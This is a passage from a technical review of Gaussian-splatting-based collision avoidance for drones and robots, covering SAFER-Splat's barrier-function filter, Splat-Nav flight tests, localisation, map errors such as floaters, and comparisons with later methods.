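| 0.4 m/s | 0.16 m/s² | 0.16 | $h$ stays positive |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.27 m/s² | −2.04 | $h$ reaches zero after 0.47 s |
| 2.0 m/s | none | −3.04 | $h$ reaches zero after 0.32 s |

The drone starts in a safe position in all three cases, and an allowed command exists in each. But above 0.48 m/s, $\psi$ starts negative and the guarantee no longer holds. The constraint then becomes badly misleading, and at 2 m/s it requires no braking. Even if the pilot commands zero acceleration at 1.5 m/s, the filter brakes only briefly and the drone uses up the whole margin in about 0.54 seconds.

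The drone could have stopped 0.25 m short of the wall by braking at $-(\alpha+\beta)v$, which brings it to rest from 1.5 m/s in 0.75 m. But the constraint also allows much weaker braking, and the quadratic program chooses the allowed command closest to the pilot's.

The missing condition is easy to meet on a finished map. A drone at rest has $\dot h = 0$, so $\psi$ is positive wherever $h$ is, and the guarantee holds from takeoff. The condition is harder to meet while the map is growing, because every new Gaussian adds a barrier whose starting conditions must hold when it appears. The second row of the table shows the case where a Gaussian appears 1 m ahead of a drone flying at 1.5 m/s.

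Xiao and Belta note that when $h$ is positive at the start, a large enough $\alpha$ always makes $\psi$ non-negative. In this example, $\alpha$ would have to be at least 3.1. With $\beta$ still at 1, the drone would need to be able to brake at about 6.2 m/s² instead of 3. If the Gaussian appeared at 0.5 m, $\alpha$ would have to exceed 7. No fixed setting works for every distance at which a new obstacle might appear, so the guarantee also depends on the drone flying slowly enough to map obstacles before it gets too close to them.

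### Simulations

The simulations compared SAFER-Splat mainly with NeRF-CBF, a safety filter for NeRF maps described in *Enforcing safety for vision-based controllers via Control Barrier Functions* (Tong, Dawson and Fan, 2022). The filter predicts where a command would take the robot one time step ahead and renders the depth image that the camera would record there. If the nearest surface in that image is too close, the filter tries random variations of the command until one passes. It cannot protect the robot from anything outside the camera's view. In Tong and colleagues' simulation, a robot started 2.5 m from a wall and drove toward it at 1 m/s. The filter intervened at 0.25 m and brought the robot to a smooth stop.

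Chen and colleagues compared SAFER-Splat with NeRF-CBF and with two simpler versions of their filter. One version wraps each ellipsoid in a sphere, which is more cautious, and the other uses only the centres of the Gaussians. They ran 100 trajectories in each of five maps: Stonehenge (100,000 Gaussians), Statues (200,000), Flightgate (300,000), Adirondacks (500,000) and a coarse version of Flightgate (15,000). A simple controller steered straight for the goal, so a robot could get stuck behind an obstacle even when the filter worked correctly.

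SAFER-Splat was 20 to 50 times faster than NeRF-CBF. It occasionally became unsafe, which Chen and colleagues attribute to noise in the simulated motion. NeRF-CBF had major safety violations, failed completely in the Stonehenge scene, and produced only a few valid trajectories in the Statues and Flightgate scenes.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to NeRF-CBF. Chen and colleagues measured safety as distance from the detailed splat map, which SAFER-Splat also used to avoid collisions. NeRF-CBF used a NeRF instead, so differences between the two maps lowered its score. It also ran on a different kind of NeRF from the one in Tong and colleagues' experiments. SAFER-Splat's speed advantage is more convincing, since NeRF-CBF has to render images before it can check a command.

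In the dense maps, the simpler version that used only the Gaussians' centres worked about as well as the full ellipsoids, because the centres were already close together. The sphere version was slightly more cautious. Chen and colleagues expect the full ellipsoids to matter most in sparse maps with large, elongated Gaussians, such as those from the first seconds of mapping. They saw the difference begin to appear in the coarse Flightgate map.

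SAFER-Splat also reports how fast the filter runs without discarding constraints, and how fast it runs on a point cloud with about six times as many points as the map had ellipsoids. The filter was slower in both cases, so its speed comes partly from discarding constraints and partly from the compactness of the splat map.

### Flights with a pilot trying to crash

For the real flights, the lab wrote SplatBridge, open-source software that builds a splat map from a robot's live sensor data. The drone sends camera images, 3D points from a time-of-flight depth sensor, and its estimated pose. SplatBridge places new Gaussians at the measured points, then keeps adjusting the Gaussians and the camera poses in the background while more images arrive. The safety filter fetches the latest map before each correction.

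The drone was a Starling 2, 22 cm across. It estimated its position from its camera and motion sensors, without the room's motion-capture cameras. A desktop computer with an RTX 4090 graphics card, connected to the drone by Wi-Fi, ran the mapping and filtering. It received the pilot's commands and sent corrected ones to the drone 15 times a second while optimising between 150,000 and 300,000 Gaussians. The theory assumes continuous correction, but at this rate a drone flying at 1.5 m/s covers 10 cm between corrections.

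In each of three scenes, the pilot repeatedly tried to fly into obstacles. The filter switched on after a warm-up of 5 to 30 seconds of flight and intervened only when the drone came close to something. The drone never crashed. In two of the scenes, $h$ briefly fell below zero, by the equivalent of 1 to 4 mm. Because $h$ includes the buffer $\epsilon$, this means the drone entered its safety margin, which is less serious than touching an obstacle.

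Chen and colleagues blame these violations on the drone's low-level controller, which did not follow the corrected commands exactly, probably because of disturbed air near the obstacles. *FastBridge* (Tscholl, Nakka and Gunter, 2026) gives a more general reason to expect such errors. The double-integrator model assumes that a quadrotor can deliver a commanded acceleration instantly, but a quadrotor has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. In simulations of a different filter based on the same model, the gap between commanded and actual acceleration was small below 1 m/s and grew rapidly with speed. The millimetre violations are therefore a poor guide to how large the errors would be in faster flight.

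Chen and colleagues write in the SAFER-Splat abstract that they verified that a human pilot "cannot invoke a collision", which is a stronger claim than these flights support. The pilot tried repeatedly in three indoor scenes without causing a collision, but the paper doesn't give the total number of attempts. Even 30 independent attempts without a crash would be consistent with a true crash rate of up to about 10% per attempt. The pilot could also have crashed during the warm-up, when the filter was off. The flights are still a useful demonstration that mapping and filtering can run together on live data while someone deliberately looks for failures.

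### Tests by other groups

Several groups have since used SAFER-Splat as the baseline for their own safety filters. They have an interest in making their filters look good, and they tested SAFER-Splat in simulation on finished maps, without the online mapping it was designed for. Their results support its safety record but show that it is slow by current standards.

In *SemSafe-3DGS*, Mollaei Khass, Cosse and Motee (2026) compared SAFER-Splat with two settings of their own filter in the four dense scenes from the original SAFER-Splat paper. SAFER-Splat stayed safe in 99.5% of trials, and their filter in 98.75% and 99.25%. If each scene had 100 trials, those rates correspond to two, five and three failures in 400, too small a difference to rank the filters. Their filter was much faster, always taking less than 3 milliseconds per step, while SAFER-Splat took between 31 milliseconds in Stonehenge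 and 186 in Adirondacks. At 186 milliseconds, SAFER-Splat could correct the drone only about five times a second.

Their filter is faster because it merges all the Gaussians into a single barrier, using a smooth approximation of the smallest clearance. The quadratic program then has only one collision constraint, so the filter doesn't need to prune any.

*Perception-Integrated Safety Critical Control via Analytic Collision Cone Barrier Functions* (Tscholl, Nakka and Gunter, 2025) instead uses a barrier that becomes negative when the robot's current velocity would carry it into an ellipsoid. Because this barrier depends on velocity as well as position, the ordinary CBF rule needs to be applied only once. On 50 trajectories through a Stonehenge map of 170,000 Gaussians, the method took a third of SAFER-Splat's computing time and had a similar success rate. But when the robot started very close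 to an obstacle, the method's quadratic program sometimes had no solution, while SAFER-Splat still avoided the obstacle.

In *FastBridge*, Tscholl and colleagues extended their barrier to the full motion of a quadrotor and compared it with SAFER-Splat at increasing speeds. The quadrotor did not collide with anything under either filter. With SAFER-Splat, it reached at most about 3.5 m/s and did not get to the goal in time on the faster runs. With the newer filter, it reached 4.5 m/s. The newer filter also computed each step 2.25 times as fast, but its paths were 15% longer at the speeds where the quadrotor reached the goal with both filters.

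PolyMerge, which replaces the ellipsoids with a smaller set of flat-sided solids, makes the largest savings. Hong and colleagues tested it in nine scenes of 1.1 to 1.6 million Gaussians and report simulations about 100 times as fast as SAFER-Splat's. The map files shrank from 474–719 MB to 8.5–67 MB. This comparison overstates PolyMerge's memory advantage, because the original files use roughly 450 bytes per Gaussian, while a collision filter needs only the centre, size and orientation, which are ten numbers, or about 40 bytes. With only those numbers stored, the 1.5 million Gaussians of the Bicycle scene would take up about 60 MB, the same as PolyMerge's version.

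The advantage is much clearer when PolyMerge merges the solids further. With 10 to 150 solids, a Crazyflie drone ran the filter on its own processor 125 to 500 times a second, while SAFER-Splat needed a desktop graphics card to run 15 times a second. The drone reached its goal in 7 to 10 of the 10 flights at each setting. With 150 solids it flew through a hoop, but with 10 the merged solids filled the hoop and the drone had to go around or got stuck. The drone relied on motion capture for its position and on a map that a larger computer had prepared beforehand.

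Mollaei Khass, Cosse and Motee (2026), in *Splat-CBF*, put SAFER-Splat, PolyMerge and a filter of their own through the same 400 trials.

| Filter | Trials without a collision | Trials that ended near the goal | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER-Splat | 99.5% | 88.5% | 33–108 ms |
| PolyMerge | 96.8% | 95.5% | about 1.2 ms |
| Splat-CBF (less cautious setting) | 99.5% | 93.3% | about 1 ms |

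PolyMerge's lower safety score is surprising because its solids cover every ellipsoid. One possible reason is that Hong and colleagues designed its filter for a robot that sets its velocity directly, whereas the simulated robot in these trials controlled its acceleration. SAFER-Splat's weakness was that it got stuck. In Old Union, the largest map, it ended near the goal in only 70% of trials.

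## From safety on the map to safety in the world

Splat-Plan and SAFER-Splat keep a robot away from collision ellipsoids. That keeps the robot away from real objects only if five conditions hold:

1. Every obstacle the robot could reach has Gaussians in the map.
2. The collision ellipsoids cover the obstacle's real surface, or fall short of it by less than the robot's spare margin.
3. Nothing has moved since the camera recorded it.
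4. The robot knows its pose in the map.
5. The robot closely follows the planned curve or the corrected command.

Chen and colleagues concede that their guarantee depends on the first condition. A wider margin can make up for small errors in coverage, pose and tracking, but not for an obstacle missing from the map or a chair that someone has moved by a metre.

### Finding the drone in the map

Splat-Loc, the second half of Splat-Nav, deals with the fourth condition. It needs one colour image and a rough guess of the camera's pose. The guess can be the previous estimate, or it can come from the drone's visual-inertial odometry (VIO), which tracks motion by combining camera images with motion-sensor readings. Splat-Loc then takes four steps:

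1. It renders a colour image and a depth image of the map from the guessed pose.
2. A neural network called SuperPoint finds distinctive points in the rendered image and in the camera image, and a second network, LightGlue, matches them.
3. The rendered depth turns each matched point in the rendered image into a point in 3D.
4. A solver looks for the pose from which these 3D points would appear where the camera saw their matches.

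The last step is known as the perspective-n-point problem. It minimises

$$\sum_k \lVert \rho_k - \pi(T\hat p_k) \rVert$$

where $\hat p_k$ is a 3D point, $\rho_k$ is the pixel where the camera saw it, $T$ is the change of pose from the guess, and $\pi$ projects a point into the image. Some matches will be wrong, so the solver also searches for a pose that most of the matches agree on and discards the rest.

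Earlier methods nudged the pose until the rendered image matched the camera image pixel by pixel, which works only if the initial guess is already close. In the Statues scene, with initial guesses off by 20° and 10 cm, Splat-Loc took 41 milliseconds per image, and its average error was within 0.05° and 4 mm. A pixel-matching baseline took 36 seconds and ended more than 2 m away. Chen and colleagues wrote that baseline themselves and used a slow way of estimating gradients, which explains part of the speed gap.

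Splat-Loc was less precise in real flights. Measured against motion capture, its errors averaged about 3° and 4 cm on the way to three of the four goals, and 5.6° and 8 cm on the way to the fourth. VIO had similar errors of about 2.4° and 4 cm, but it drifts and measures position from wherever it was switched on, so the team had to restart it at the same spot before every flight. Splat-Loc doesn't need this because it estimates position directly in the map's coordinates.

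Splat-Loc runs at about 25 Hz on a desktop computer, but the drone sent images only about three times a second. At 0.5 m/s, it moved about 17 cm between images, so VIO had to track its position in the meantime. VIO also supplied Splat-Loc's initial guesses and the coordinates in which the drone steered. Splat-Loc estimated the offset between those coordinates and the map's so that the drone could follow a path planned in the map. A 3° rotation error in that offset shifts a waypoint by about 5 cm for every metre between it and the drone.

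Another group's trial suggests that long routes are harder for Splat-Nav. In *GS-PRM*, Siddique, Han and Kim (2026) ran it twice on each of two routes with a wheeled robot. It completed a 27 m route through a cluttered laboratory both times, but covered 40% of the legs on a 73 m corridor route. The corridor had plain walls and uneven light, which make image features hard to match, though the experiment did not isolate the cause. The group's own planner finished both routes when paired with a simple controller that kept correcting the robot's pose against rendered images.

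### 120 flights with 7 cm to spare

Chen and colleagues tested all of Splat-Nav in an indoor maze. The operators named a goal in words (a keyboard, a beach ball, a phone book or a microwave), and the drone had to reach it. The map for these flights also stored language features with each Gaussian, so the software could locate an object from its name.

The drone flew under three control schemes. In the first, it planned a path once at the start and followed it. In the other two, it kept replanning from its estimated position, which came from VIO in the second scheme and Splat-Loc in the third. It flew each combination ten times, for a total of 120 flights. The paper also gives totals of 124 and 126 without explaining the difference, which may come from separate tests of speed and endurance.

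Only one of the 120 flights had a collision. It used Splat-Loc and was heading for the keyboard. The drone's camera faced the edge of the scene, where the team had taken few training images, and the drone flew past its goal. The planned path may have been good, but Splat-Loc could no longer locate the drone along it.

One failure in 40 Splat-Loc flights gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1% to 13% for the failure rate. The other two schemes had no failures in 80 flights, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 4.5%, so the flights can't establish whether Splat-Loc is more or less dangerous. Even these ranges understate the uncertainty, since every flight began at the same point and went to one of four goals, and they provide little evidence about failure rates in a different building.

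The safety margin was only 7 cm, which had to cover errors in pose, map and tracking together. The planner treated the drone as a sphere of radius 0.25 m, while its true radius, measured to the farthest corner, was 0.18 m. The paper prints both figures in centimetres, evidently by mistake. A typical position error of 4 cm towards an obstacle uses up more than half the margin, and the 8 cm average error on the keyboard flights exceeds it. However, the drone was only 10 cm tall, so when level it had about 20 cm to spare both above and below.

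Motion capture showed that under all three schemes, the 0.25 m sphere sometimes overlapped the map's ellipsoids, although the drone touched nothing. Chen and colleagues attribute the overlaps to the oversized sphere, imperfect tracking, and errors in aligning the motion-capture system with the map. The spare 7 cm helped the drone avoid real collisions when the sphere overlapped obstacles on the map.

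The fifth condition failed as speed increased. Chen and colleagues raised the top speed from 0.5 m/s until, at 1.5 m/s, the drone could no longer follow its waypoints accurately enough to avoid collisions.

### Good pictures, wrong geometry

The drone's maze had good training images except at its edges. Real scans are often worse, and this is hard to tell from the rendered images. Park and colleagues show a scene that looks convincing when rendered, even though many of its Gaussians lie well away from the rendered surface.

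In their tests on the Tokyo scan, the best planner that treated each flat Gaussian as an obstacle passed 13 of the 50 path checks, even with 10 cm of tolerance. Their own planner, which gets surfaces from rendered depth, passed 40. In the computer-generated Stonehenge scene, the two approaches scored 45 and 48 respectively, so the gap was much larger on the real scan.

Rendered depth alone does not solve the problem, though. A third planner also used it, but first converted it into a grid of distances to obstacles, and passed only 12 of the 50 Tokyo checks. The counts also don't separate collisions from failures to find a path, and the Tokyo mesh is itself an approximation of a site that the cameras only partly captured.

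GS-PRM is unusually explicit about the conditions rendered depth must meet. Siddique and colleagues prove that its paths avoid physical obstacles if two assumptions hold. Along every ray that meets an obstacle, the map must become sufficiently opaque before the ray reaches the true surface. The rays must also cover the robot's whole body and path, and the planner must treat poorly reconstructed space as unknown and avoid it.

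The second assumption weakens the first of the five conditions. The map may now omit an obstacle, as long as the obstacle is somewhere the planner already treats the map as unreliable. But a glass door in a well-photographed hallway would still violate the first assumption.

In a simulated building with known geometry, GS-PRM accepted about 20% of sampled positions as free, and none of these were in collision. It rejected another 28% that were also free, more than half of all the free positions, mainly because it allows for the robot's size and a safety clearance. A robot can still find a path through a hall despite these rejections, but perhaps not through a narrow doorway.

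### Floaters and the temptation to delete them

Floaters appear in the map as obstacles that don't exist in the real world. Marticorena, Fischer and Suenderhauf (2025) measured their effect in *ReMoSPLAT*, using a simulated robot arm with a wheeled base in a map of a real office. They added 1,000 random points to the 50,000 used to start the fitting, and the finished map contained a cloud of floating ellipsoids.

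The arm had seven targets, one of them deliberately out of reach. In the clean map it reached the other six, whether it measured distance to the ellipsoids, as SAFER-Splat does, or to surfaces in rendered depth. In the map with floaters, it reached none using the ellipsoids and four using rendered depth. It had no collisions in the rendered-depth runs, but it still got stuck in places.

For the second method, Marticorena and colleagues model the robot as 77 spheres and place six virtual cameras at the centre of each, all facing different directions. Each camera places the surface where the Gaussians along a ray have blocked half the light. A few faint floaters don't block that much, so the robot ignores them. The method no longer treats every Gaussian as solid, but it still assumes a complete, static map and a known pose. It also creates a new risk that the robot will ignore a real surface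 that the map renders faintly, such as a window.

Deleting floaters outright carries a similar risk. Before their drone flights, Hong and colleagues removed every grid cell that fewer than 30 ellipsoids touched. This may clear away stray blobs, but it could also delete a plain wall made of a few large Gaussians. PolyMerge's proof that its solids cover every ellipsoid applies to the full grid, so it no longer holds for the drone's map once the filter has removed occupied cells. Hong and colleagues checked by eye that the remaining solids fitted the objects in the room, which is reasonable for one room but doesn't guarantee that the solids cover every ellipsoid.

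Khorrambakht and colleagues use a narrower rule in CollisionSplatting and discard only Gaussians that are both very faint and very large. They acknowledge that the method assumes the obstacles that matter are not highly transparent.

### Wider margins and collision probabilities

The simplest way to handle map error is to enlarge the collision ellipsoids by raising the cutoff $\gamma$. Chen and colleagues also suggest enlarging the robot's ellipsoid when its pose is uncertain. These changes relax the second and fourth conditions by a chosen amount. They do not help with moving obstacles or with missing ones, which have no ellipsoid to enlarge.

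Adding 5 cm to the robot's radius covers any surface error of up to 5 cm, provided pose and tracking errors don't use up the same margin. Raising the cutoff adds margin in proportion to each Gaussian's size. The covariance describes a Gaussian's spread, not the error in its position, so a small Gaussian that is badly misplaced gets little extra margin. Suppose a Gaussian is 1 cm thick (one standard deviation) and the fit has placed it 10 cm behind the real wall. Even the 99% ellipsoid reaches only 3.4 cm towards the robot, 6.6 cm short of the wall.

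This objection also applies to several methods described in probabilistic terms. CollisionSplatting treats each Gaussian as a distribution over the possible positions of a point obstacle. It calculates the standard deviation of the clearance under that distribution and subtracts $n_\sigma$ times that value from the clearance. Raising $n_\sigma$ from 0 to 2 in Stonehenge made the final paths 23% longer and increased their minimum distance from a Gaussian's centre by about half. But Khorrambakht and colleagues call the underlying uncertainty uncalibrated, so $n_\sigma = 2$ does not correspond to any known collision rate.

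Poorly photographed regions often contain large Gaussians, so the method tends to add caution where the map is weakest. The researchers tested this by fitting maps with larger and larger Gaussians, and the paths became longer. They did not check whether large Gaussians are further from the true surface. A Gaussian on a blank wall, for example, may be large only because there is no detail to represent.

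SPLANNING, a planner for robot arms, goes further by computing an upper bound on the probability of collision. According to Khorrambakht and colleagues, it integrates the map's density over the robot's volume, much as CATNIPS did for NeRFs. The bound requires a specially normalised splat map and applies only to that map. The planner doesn't have to decide where each blob ends, but errors in the map still carry over to the bound.

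None of these methods gives a calibrated bound on map error. Finding one would require fitting many maps, comparing them with accurate laser scans, and calculating the margin that covers the true surface a stated fraction of the time, such as 99%. The bound would hold only for similar cameras, scenes and ways of taking photographs, but it would still be more useful to someone choosing a drone's safety buffer than a percentile of each Gaussian's mass.

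### Looking before moving

A robot with a camera can also improve a bad map by taking more pictures. Khass, Cosse and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Active Perception and Control in 3D Gaussian Splatting Fields*, combine this with a safety filter. They score a possible viewpoint by

$$I = \operatorname{tr}\left(H_{\text{view}}\, H_{\text{map}}^{-1}\right)$$

where $H_{\text{view}}$ measures how tightly an image from that viewpoint would pin down the Gaussians' parameters, and $H_{\text{map}}$ measures how tightly earlier images have already done so. The score is high for views of things that the map knows poorly. Only Gaussians near the planned path count, and the filter looks further afield around risky stretches.

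At each step, the filter tries to keep the camera pointing roughly in the direction in which this score rises. This can conflict with safety, because a cautious robot avoids poorly known regions. Khass and colleagues therefore make safety a hard constraint and let the filter violate the viewing constraint with a penalty. In their simulations of a wheeled robot, the camera followed the informative direction in open space and stopped following it in tight spots. That is the right priority, but the robot may stop looking for map errors just when it is closest to obstacles.

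The safety constraint measures risk as the average distance to an obstacle over the worst cases. For a round Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, averaging the nearest 10% of cases puts the obstacle about $1.75\sigma$ closer than the Gaussian's centre. The risk measure therefore amounts to another cutoff, with the same weakness when a small Gaussian is in the wrong place.

The method relaxes the first two conditions, because the map no longer has to be good before the robot sets out. It still assumes a static scene and a known pose. The safety constraint also covers only Gaussians already in the map, so it doesn't stop the robot from entering unseen space. A filter that treated unseen space as occupied, as GS-PRM does, would prevent this, but the robot would move more slowly through new places.

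In the Splat-Nav paper, Chen and colleagues proposed that a robot gather extra images of low-quality regions and update its map as it moves. They also suggested routes that keep the camera on feature-rich areas, which might have prevented the keyboard failure. In VISTA, a 2026 paper from Schwager's lab, Nagami, Chen and colleagues describe robots that build a splat map as they explore, concentrating on the parts relevant to a task given in words.

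### When things move

Chen and colleagues write that Splat-Plan is fast enough to extend easily to moving scenes once a moving splat map is available. This seems too optimistic. At two plans per second, a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 70 cm between plans, ten times the spare margin in the maze flights. A safe path would have to avoid where the person is going to be, which requires a prediction of their movement as well as an up-to-date map.

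SAFER-Splat's mathematics would also have to change, because its constraint uses only the robot's velocity to calculate how fast the clearance is shrinking. If a person walks towards a hovering drone, the filter calculates a closing speed of zero. Adding the obstacle's velocity to the formula is easy, but the robot would then have to estimate that velocity from its images, which would introduce new errors.

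No tests have yet shown how large these problems are. Splat-Nav's flights took place in a static maze, and PolyMerge, ReMoSPLAT, GS-PRM and the active-perception filter all leave moving obstacles to future work.
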